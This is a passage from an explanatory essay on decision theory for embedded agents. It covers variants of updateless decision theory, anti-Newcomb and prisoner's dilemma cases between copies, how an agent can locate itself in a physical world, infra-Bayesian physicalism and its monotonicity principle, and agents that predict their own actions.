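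If formula (2) leads the successor to take one box, it does the same in Omega's simulation, so the second box is full and the successor gets $1,000,000. If it had followed Kosoy's recommendation, it would have got $1,000. Taking one box counts as a failure only from the precursor's position, because with the box full, a successor that took both would have got $1,001,000.

### Supposing a particular program

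Kosoy removes the connection by having the agent suppose that P built one particular kind of program:

(3) A(*i*) = (argmax<sub>*f*: I → O</sub> E[U() | P() = LUT(*f*)])(*i*)

LUT(*f*) is a program that stores every output of *f* in a lookup table. It doesn't reason by any formula, so supposing that P built it provides no evidence about what formula (3) recommends. If Omega simulates an agent that uses formula (3), the successor can treat the contents of the box as fixed and take both boxes.

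The trouble is the size of the table. An input of only 300 bits has 2<sup>300</sup> possible values, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, and the table needs an entry for each. It makes no sense to search through such tables or to imagine one running on the agent's hardware. Kosoy's next formula replaces tables with ordinary programs, written π:

(4) A(*i*) = (argmax<sub>π</sub> E[U() | P() = π])(*i*)

A short program can produce the same outputs as an enormous table. But the best π might be a program that itself works by formula (4). To evaluate it, the agent would have to carry out the calculation it is already in the middle of, and it might never finish. Kosoy therefore gives the agent a total time T and divides it into T₁ for choosing a program and T₂ for running it:

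(4′) A(*i*) = (argmax<sub>π</sub> E[U() | P() = S<sub>T₁</sub>(π)])(*i*)

In this formula, S<sub>T₁</sub>(π) is a program that does nothing for time T₁ and then runs π for the remaining time. The agent spends T₁ looking for the best π and T₂ running it on the actual input. The limit T₁ ensures that the search ends, and the delay gives the imagined program the same time T₂ to run π as the real agent has. The agent ignores its input throughout T₁, which Kosoy considers inefficient, though she points out that the original UDT has the same fault.

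An agent can save time by considering only the input it received:

(5) A(*i*) = argmax<sub>*o* in O</sub> E[U() | P() is in F<sub>*i*,*o*</sub>]

F<sub>*i*,*o*</sub> is the set of programs that begin with the instruction "if the input is *i*, return *o* and stop". This formula also avoids quining, but it leaves open what the program does with any other input, so it fails on a large class of problems. The two numbered copies that get $10 for choosing different letters are an example, since each has to take into account what the program returns for the other number. Kosoy's last version fills the gap with the agent's own code:

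(6) A(*i*) = argmax<sub>*o* in O</sub> E[U() | P() = F̂<sub>*i*,*o*</sub>(A)]

Here F̂<sub>*i*,*o*</sub>(A) is the text of A with the same instruction added at the beginning. For every other input, the imagined program behaves as the agent really does. The agent needs its own source code to write this down, so this approach again requires quining. Kosoy hopes that instances with different inputs would then coordinate, since they share a utility function, but she doesn't prove it.

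Dai raised a problem with all the versions that have a precursor. If the successor has more computing power than its precursor, it can run P and see what P returned. It then knows that P returned A, so to evaluate any alternative, such as a lookup table, it has to work out what would follow from a statement it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested estimating the expected utility with only as much computation as the precursor had. The successor could use its extra power to consider more candidates or, under formula (4′), to run the program it chose. She said she needed to think more about this.

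A human precursor causes a more practical problem, because a programmer can't write a formal model of herself into the agent. Kosoy planned to replace the programmer with a generic precursor, defined partly by a specification of the agent's hardware.

### Any algorithm can lose

In the first reply to the post, a commenter called Manfred argued that Omega can single out any algorithm for punishment, so every decision theory must lose on some problems and it is fruitless to demand one that never does. Another commenter, KnaveOfAllTrades, imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm. The algorithm fails in that world, but this is no reason to reject it. According to KnaveOfAllTrades, a failure counts against a decision theory only if some other theory doesn't fail in an analogous way, and what "analogous" means may be an open problem.

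Kosoy agreed that no theory can be best for every problem. She restricted her claim to *decision-determined* problems, a term she took from Yudkowsky, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions, not on the algorithm that produces them. This excludes the proton beam case, because the beam destroys the agent before it decides anything. It does not exclude the anti-Newcomb problem, because with a UDT agent in the simulation, every player gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, whatever code the player runs.

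She then described a harder problem that also meets the restriction. An agent picks one of several options, and Omega penalizes it if it picks the option that XDT would pick. If XDT always picks the same option, it is the only theory certain to lose. Kosoy solves this by letting XDT choose at random. If XDT picks each of ten options with equal probability, Omega penalizes every agent with probability one tenth, including those that use XDT.

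A commenter called V_V objected that Omega could predict the player's probabilities and penalize any particular set. Kosoy answered that if Omega copies the player and penalizes a set of probabilities named in advance, the player can use different ones. If Omega compares the player's single decision with XDT's probabilities, choosing each option with equal probability still protects XDT. But Omega could also run a copy of the player and a copy of XDT many times each and penalize the player if the two sets of results are close, as they always would be for an XDT agent.

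Kosoy's agent needs a "password" to escape, a random string that its precursor gives it before Omega makes any copies. All the agent's copies share the string, but Omega can't use it elsewhere. The agent can use the string to set its probabilities, so that they differ from those of an XDT agent without the string. Someone objected that this defeats the purpose of having Omega as a predictor. Kosoy disagreed, because Omega can still predict the player by copying it with its password, as Newcomb's problem requires.

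Her restriction handles the proton beam problem, but it doesn't settle the anti-Newcomb problem with XDT in the simulation. Manfred thought that an XDT agent who knows it faces this problem should take one box and get $1,000,000. Kosoy replied that taking two boxes brings $1,000 and taking one brings $0. Manfred answered that these figures hold only if XDT takes both boxes, since an XDT agent's decision also determines what is in the second box.

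The table gives the payoffs for both possibilities.

| | XDT agent gets | Another agent taking one box gets | Another agent taking both gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XDT takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT takes both | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Manfred judges the rows by what the XDT agent gets, so he prefers the first. Kosoy defines the correct algorithm as one that brings a rational precursor at least as much as any other algorithm the precursor could build. The first row fails this test, because a precursor could get $1,000 more by building an agent that takes both boxes. In the second row, no other agent would do better for the precursor.

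Her test has the same form as a Nash equilibrium, because it holds the simulation fixed while the precursor considers a change. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable result is much worse than another possible one. So the anti-Newcomb problem shows that another agent can beat UDT, but whether this is a fault depends on whether a decision theory should maximize its own payoff or avoid doing worse than its rivals.

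### What quining is for

One commenter defended quining because it lets an agent cooperate with copies of itself, for example in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other. The commenter thought an agent that locates itself by its origin would fail to cooperate there. Another participant gave the more technical reason that quining lets researchers study decision theories with provability logic, which has fast methods for working out what the agents will do.

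Kosoy replied that agents defined by their origin can cooperate too. If two XDT agents have symmetric precursors, supposing that one precursor built a cooperator implies that the other did too. Each agent therefore compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates. She also argued that an agent using formula (4′) can cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, because the program π it chooses may itself be a UDT agent. Her other formulas didn't seem to allow this, which she counted in favor of (4′).

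Kosoy didn't dispute that an agent can recognise its copies and know they will act alike, but she denied that acting on this knowledge is always rational for the precursor. It is rational if the other copy is logically related to the precursor's decision, but not if that copy exists by coincidence. There is a logical relation if, for example, Omega copied the successor after the precursor built it, or copied the precursor and used that copy to build a second successor.

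The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma support this. Suppose a precursor is choosing a program for machine A and could submit C, which cooperates with exact copies of itself. The table gives the precursor's payoff.

| What runs on machine B | Precursor submits C | Precursor submits a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of whatever the precursor submits | 3 | 1 |
| CliqueBot, reading the submitted code (C is also CliqueBot) | 3 | 1 |
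| C, by coincidence, without reading the submitted code | 3 | 4 |

In the first row, the precursor's choice determines the code on both machines. In the second row, the reason machine B runs CliqueBot doesn't matter. Even if two programmers wrote the same text by chance, CliqueBot still reads what the precursor submits, and any program other than CliqueBot earns at most 1. In the commenter's example, the precursor therefore has a good reason to cooperate even with a coincidental copy.

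In the third row, by contrast, the program on machine B has a description of the situation in which both machines run C, and it cooperates whatever the precursor submits. A precursor who knows this gets 4 by building a defector and 3 by building C.

But only a precursor who submits a different text can get the 4. Suppose she builds an agent that defects whenever it judges a copy to be coincidental, and machine B happens to run the same text. Both programs then reach the same judgment and defect, and she earns 1. Kosoy's argument therefore applies to the precursor's choice of what to build. An agent already facing an exact copy with the same input can't get 4, so it can't do better than joint cooperation.

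### An unlikely match

*Lucky Omega Problem*, a forum post, describes a coincidental copy in more detail. A programmer who is tired of Omega's puzzles has written one general agent that tries to maximize the programmer's utility. For each new puzzle, the programmer pastes the problem statement into the agent and submits it.

In the latest puzzle, Omega picks a program X at random from all programs up to a certain length. The submitted program plays a prisoner's dilemma against X. Before the submitted program moves, Omega truthfully tells it whether X has the same source code. Omega always tells X "yes", even if that is false. Only the programmer's payoff counts. Should an agent that is told "yes" cooperate?

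Suppose the programmer receives machine A's payoffs from the earlier table, with X in place of machine B. Compare an agent that cooperates on "yes" and defects on "no" with a program that always defects. They make different moves only when X is the agent's exact text, where the agent gets 3 and the defector would have got 4. If the probability of drawing that text is *p*, the programmer loses *p* on average by submitting the agent instead of the defector. But once the agent has received "yes", its copy will make the same move it does, so the agent can only get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

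Formula (1) recommends cooperation here because the agent supposes that its own text gives a different output, which changes both programs' moves when X is that text. Formula (3) recommends defection because the agent supposes that the programmer submitted a different program, while the chance of drawing each X stays the same.

The post attributes defection to UDT, which it describes as behaving like the best program one could have submitted. In most problems this description and formula (1) give the same answer, but they differ when a copy exists by coincidence, so the label "UDT" doesn't determine what an agent should do about such a copy.

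More surprisingly, the post concludes that causal decision theory recommends cooperation. The agent doesn't know whether it is the submitted program or X. Cooperating raises the programmer's payoff by 3 if the agent is X and lowers it by 1 if it is the submitted program, so cooperating is better if the chance of being X is above one quarter. The post argues that this chance is very high, because X always receives "yes" and the submitted program almost never does, but even a one-half chance would be enough. Yet a causal decision theorist would advise the programmer to submit a program that always defects.

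One commenter traced the conflict to how Omega picks X. The programmer would want an agent that cooperates on "yes" if Omega always picked X to match the submitted program, but wants one that defects on "yes" because Omega picks X at random. The commenter thought an agent could reasonably do either, but preferred cooperating, because such an agent has never been unsure which answer it would receive. Another commenter thought defecting was right and saw nothing odd in it. A similar choice arises in counterfactual mugging once the agent knows that the coin landed heads.

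### An opponent drawn at random

Unrelated designers will rarely write identical code by chance, but they could easily build agents that reason in the same way. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagines two people who each design an AI. The AIs face several problems alone, then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. The commenter doesn't think it irrational for people to defect in such a game, and argues that designers who would defect should make their AIs defect too, even if this requires an exception in an otherwise general decision algorithm.

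To avoid such exceptions, the commenter suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI works out what its creator would have written in a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and returns the entry for the input it received. This rule is very close to Kosoy's formula (3). One reply was that people can act on their preferences but can't state them in full, so the creator couldn't specify what the table should achieve.

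Dai connected Kosoy's post to a related problem. Suppose most agents in the universe use UDT, and one of them plays a prisoner's dilemma against a randomly chosen agent. The UDT agent should be willing to cooperate, because its opponent probably reasons the same way. But humans are not yet UDT agents, so they might do better by building some other kind of agent, which could defect.

For example, suppose 99% of agents use UDT and cooperate, while 1% follow causal decision theory and defect. A UDT agent earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 on average. A causal agent earns 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1 = 3.97. A designer who adds one agent to this population gains 1 by making it causal, as in the third row of the earlier table. The UDT agents can't get the same gain by changing their shared decision, because if they all defected, each would earn 1.

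Kosoy thought her formulas handled an earlier version of this problem, in which Omega supplies the opponents. Those opponents cooperate no matter which program the designer submits, so an agent defects if it reasons from its precursor's position. She doubted the problem realistically modeled bargaining between agents in different universes, since such agents would know whom they were cooperating with. Dai replied that he had in mind a human-built AI meeting an alien AI in space. Each side chooses whether to build up arms. If only one does, it can conquer the other, and if both do, they waste resources on a stalemate.

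Dai concluded that if both AIs used Kosoy's theory, the human AI's choice would depend on how strongly it thinks its designer's decision is correlated with the alien designer's. The earlier calculation for a possible copy applies with designers in place of programs, so building a cooperator is better if there is more than a one-third chance that the other designer necessarily makes the same choice. Knowing that the two AIs use the same decision theory isn't enough to determine this chance, because their designers may have arrived at the theory separately.

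## Can an agent in a physical world find itself by its source code?

In the world programs so far, the agent appears as a call such as `agent()`, or at least as a computation inside a known program. A physical world consists of particles and fields, and a complete list of their positions and strengths would not mark any part as the agent. *Embedded Agency* adds that a physical agent is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings.

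In a forum discussion of UDT, one participant gave the example of an agent whose world program is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Some pattern of cells forms a computer, whose operating system runs the agent. The agent knows the rules of the grid and, by quining, its own source code in a high-level programming language, but it doesn't know which cells form a transistor.

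In principle, Slepnev's agent could still search for proofs about how the grid depends on what `agent()` returns, but each proof would have to trace the computation from the program's text through the operating system and the circuits to the grid's cells. The agent would also need a complete description of a world much larger than itself. Without such proofs, it needs a rule specifying which physical processes run which computations.

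### Too loose or too strict

Suppose the agent's program passes through four internal states and then sends "cooperate". A loose rule might count any process as running the program if we can pair its successive states with the program's. A stone warming in the sun passes through 15.1, 15.2, 15.3 and 15.4 degrees. If we pair these temperatures, in order, with the program's four states, the stone counts as running the program. With other pairings, the same stone counts as running a program that sends "defect", or any other program with four states.

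In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this rule would find a copy of itself in almost any opponent. Even if machine B runs "always defect", some pairing matches its voltages to the agent's states, so the agent cooperates with its supposed copy and earns 0.

A strict rule for recognising copies might require a memory chip that stores the agent's source code with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. Suppose machine B runs exactly the same source code on a chip that uses the opposite voltages. The agent on machine A doesn't recognise the copy, so it treats B's move as fixed and defects. Machine B runs the same code on the same description of the situation, so it defects too. Each earns 1, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

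We could require that the pairing also hold for inputs the program didn't receive. The stone fails this test, because it would have warmed the same way whatever the input. We could also prefer short pairings. The reversed chip needs only the instruction "read 0 volts as 1", while the stone needs a separate entry for every step. But someone still has to decide how short a pairing must be, and an accurate description of how real hardware runs a program may be long.

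### Exact and partial self-knowledge

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) describes a wider problem called *naturalized induction*. The leading models of how to learn from experience don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. In Bensinger's toy example, an algorithm receives a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow and has to predict the next color. It could do this well without representing the machine that runs it.

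Commenters on the post discussed whether an agent needs an exact, quined description of itself. One reader pointed out that people have only an inexact and partly false picture of themselves, yet can more or less find themselves in a model of the world if someone directs them to roughly the right part. The reader suspected that researchers assume exact self-knowledge because it makes agents easier to reason about, but would not be surprised by a proof that agents need it.

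Another participant agreed that recognition from partial knowledge would be useful, but said that nobody knew how to do it mathematically. Human intuition approximates it, but evolution probably didn't give people a method that is correct in general.

The first reader also imagined a function F that takes a model of physics and a word, and returns what the word refers to in that model. For the word "me", F would return an arrangement of billiard balls in a Newtonian model and a region of the wavefunction in a quantum one. The reply was that defining F is the big problem. Even an agent with its exact source code needs something like F, because its code is text and its world contains only physical states.

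An agent can find itself using a rough description of itself if nothing else in the world fits that description. But if many programs resemble the agent and some of them make different moves, it needs an exact description to work out which ones its decision controls.

### Beliefs about computations and physics

The most developed attempt at a rule is Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They start by criticizing *bridge rules*, which translate physical states into an agent's observations, such as camera pixels, and its actions into physical states. A standard learning agent needs a bridge rule in every hypothesis about its world, which makes each hypothesis longer. The agent also begins with no reason to expect that it is a robot rather than a random clump of dust in space, because a bridge rule for either is about equally hard to write.

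Bridge rules also give the agent's own observations too much importance. "Every pixel is black" is simple to state in terms of a camera but complicated to state in terms of particles. An agent that describes the world through its camera might therefore take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when the picture goes black. Kosoy and Appel write that throwing a towel over the camera should not break physics.

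Their agent has joint beliefs about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. The table defines the main objects and gives an example in which a single program, P, returns 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when P returns 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The set of *computational universes*, each of which is a list with one possible output for every program | "P returns 0" and "P returns 1" |
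| Φ | The set of possible physical states | "Lamp off" and "lamp on" |
| Θ | The agent's joint belief about which list is correct and which physical state occurs | The lamp is on exactly when P returns 1 |
| α | The set of lists that the physical facts leave open | If the lamp is on, only "P returns 1" |

The *bridge transform* computes which sets α are compatible with the joint belief Θ. If every list in α gives the same output for a program, the physical facts determine that output, and the program counts as running under the theory.

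To test a proposed α, the transform replaces the correct list with any other list in α and leaves the physical state unchanged. Θ must still allow the result. Suppose the lamp is on and α contains both "P returns 1" and "P returns 0". Replacing the first with the second gives a world where the lamp is on although P returns 0, which Θ rules out. So α can contain only "P returns 1", and the universe runs P. If the lamp were on regardless of what P returned, Θ would allow the replacement, and P would not have to be running.

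The connection can also be partial. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P returns 1 and 0.3 if P returns 0. We can divide this into three cases: with probability 0.3 the lamp is on whatever P returns, with probability 0.1 it is off whatever P returns, and with probability 0.6 it shows P's output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform then allows a probability of at most 0.4 that P isn't running.

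This rule doesn't depend on how a machine encodes its states. The chip with reversed voltages runs the agent because its voltages depend on what the agent's program returns. The stone's temperature doesn't depend on that, so it gives no reason to think the program is running. The rule still counts a wide range of things as running a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post on the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe has run if anyone has entered it into a working calculator, worked it out mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

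The test requires the agent to be uncertain about what programs return. If it knew every output from the start, α would only ever contain one list, and every program would count as running. According to Kosoy, ordinary probabilities over the outputs don't avoid this problem. The theory therefore uses *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, without treating any as more likely than another. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

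Any fact that Θ takes for granted counts as physically present, so which programs are running may seem to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the physical world contains a record of it. They leave open whether this makes the rule objective.

### How the agent finds itself

The lists in Γ also have entries for the agent's own program, G. For each history *h* of past actions and observations, G(*h*) is the action that the agent's code returns. The agent can get its code by quining, which lets it identify these entries. The bridge transform then determines which histories the universe runs G on. A hypothesis may imply that the universe contains zero, one, or many copies of the agent.

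For the two machines in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent needs a hypothesis in which both machines' signals depend on what G returns. When the agent supposes a different output for G, both signals change, so it compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1. It doesn't have to find its source code stored in either machine.

Unlike UDT, the theory doesn't make the agent responsible for copies with false memories. Suppose someone starts a copy that seems to remember pressing a button yesterday, but nobody ran the agent's code yesterday. When the agent compares policies, it ignores what this copy would do. A history counts only if the universe ran G at every earlier point in it and G returned the actions that the history records. Kosoy and Appel adopt this restriction because an agent can't learn from experience unless it can trust its memory, but they call their definition tentative.

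### Why running more programs can never be worse

The main criticism of the theory is that it limits what its agents can want. An agent tries to minimize a *loss*, which depends on what programs return and which of them are running. By the *monotonicity principle*, running more programs can never increase the loss.

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and having only one at least as high as having neither, even if the red room is a torture chamber. A selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst possible outcome and can never regard additional copies of itself as bad. For other agents, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything they care about.

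The principle holds because the bridge transform can show that a program is running but can't show that one isn't, since a closer look at the world might reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Suppose we give the red room a loss of 5. The agent assumes the worst case its beliefs allow, in which the red-room program is already running somewhere unnoticed. It expects the loss of 5 whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid the red room.

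A critic gives a more disturbing example, in which an agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes that countless copies of this torture are already happening, perhaps inside quarks, but that no copies of the child are getting the ice cream. If more copies of the same suffering add little to its badness, the agent accepts the offer.

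Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and offer four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. A separate theory might be necessary for agents that treat their own point of view as special.
2. The formalism is wrong. They mention a simple change that would remove the principle, but expect that it would interfere with learning.
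3. No agent can be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may really be giving some probability to an afterlife.
4. The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

About a year later, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She replied to the critic that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows that anything might be running somewhere. The theory makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. She suspects these properties matter for learning but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

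*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the transform with a "conservative" version that counts a program as running only if the agent's beliefs give a reason why it must be. If the lamp is on regardless of what P returns, P may be running under the original transform but isn't under the conservative one. A loss for the red room now makes a difference, because the agent no longer assumes that the red-room program is already running. This answers the objection about what agents can want, but an agent still can't become confident from experience that a program isn't running, which limits what anyone can prove about how well it learns.

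### Agents that cannot read their own code

People have no access to anything like their source code. One participant in a forum discussion called quining a possible "stopgap" and suggested that people might identify themselves by their experiences instead. To evaluate an option, you would consider what would happen if everyone with exactly your experiences and memories chose it.

Another participant objected with the case of two people who have identical memories. One of them, Bob, is normal. The other has the mental equivalent of a *rootkit*, hidden software that changes what a computer does. If both identify themselves by their memories, each concludes that the other will act as he does, and each decides to cooperate. Bob does cooperate, but the rootkit makes the other man defect. In our payoff table, Bob earns 0 and the other man earns 4.

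The objector suggested comparing lines of reasoning instead. Before defecting, you would ask whether the argument that led you to defect would also occur to Bob, and whether he would find it overwhelmingly convincing. This resembles quining, because the argument has to refer to a copy of itself in Bob's mind. Someone replied that this approach treats the argument as a complete agent and assumes that this smaller agent knows itself perfectly. The approach also works only if the argument controls what the person does, which isn't true of the man with the hidden flaw.

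Kosoy had earlier wanted a theory that didn't need quining, partly because agents like people have no source code. She later decided that this was not a problem for infra-Bayesian physicalism, for a different reason in each of the theory's two uses.

When you use the theory to decide what to do, you can always assume quining, because the procedure it prescribes can contain its own source code even though you don't know yours. In effect, you run a physicalist agent inside yourself that has your beliefs and goals.

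When the theory describes an existing agent, only the person or program assessing the agent needs to know its code. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's *physicalist intelligence* by comparing its policy with policies drawn at random. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent scores 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

The answer for the prescriptive use depends on the person following the procedure. If the procedure recommends cooperating but a hidden flaw makes the person defect, the procedure has an accurate copy of its own code but predicts the person's move incorrectly. Predicting two people's moves still requires knowing how reliably each of them follows the procedure.

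Kosoy also points out that the same theory has different quines, which may recommend different actions. She thinks this might help with the anti-Newcomb problem, where a UDT agent might do as well as a causal agent if its source code differs from the simulated agent's.

### Predicting oneself without source code

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions the same way they predict everything else. A standard learning agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. Their agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both the agent's behavior and its environment. It updates these beliefs after each observation and each of its own actions. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do.

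For example, suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives a probability of 0.4 to both players cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each outcome in which only one cooperates. To evaluate cooperation, it considers only the universes where it cooperates. The other player cooperates in these with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that treated its own policy as separate would use the overall probability of 0.5 in both calculations and defect.

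This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, but the agent learns the correlation instead of being given it in the problem. The agent doesn't need to see the other player's code, and the players don't have to be exact copies. They could be versions of the same AI model or have arrived at similar strategies separately.

The main theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's initial beliefs give positive probability to the universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true correlations instead of the believed ones. Two identical agents can cooperate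 in an embedded equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although joint defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that similar agents will cooperate. Each agent's beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but an agent that never cooperates may never learn how a similar agent would have responded. Two agents that both believe their moves are independent could therefore keep defecting.

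The grain of truth is also hard to achieve when agents learn about each other. Suppose agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its list of possibilities. This may change agent 1's own best policy, so agent 2 has to add the new policy to its list, which may change agent 2's policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that avoids this loop. It can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor, and its hypotheses include every computable universe. The predictor is an idealised construction that no one could run as a program.

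The predictor gives simpler universes a higher initial probability, so it favors universes whose agents are similar. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents may take 2,000, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000 because the second description can refer to the first. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such beliefs always expects some connection between its own policy and its environment, which may contain other agents. This agent can recognise degrees of similarity, unlike a quining agent that compares texts, which finds only a match or no match.

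Self-prediction may also help the man with the hidden flaw. His memories of deciding to cooperate don't reveal the flaw, but if he plays repeatedly and sees himself defect, he can learn to predict that he will defect.

Because these agents treat their choices as evidence, they can be blackmailed in the same way as the investment agent described earlier. Their beliefs are about sequences of actions and observations, so they don't have to work out which physical processes run their code. But this means they still describe the world from one agent's point of view, and Kosoy and Appel's objection about the towel on the camera seems to apply to them too.
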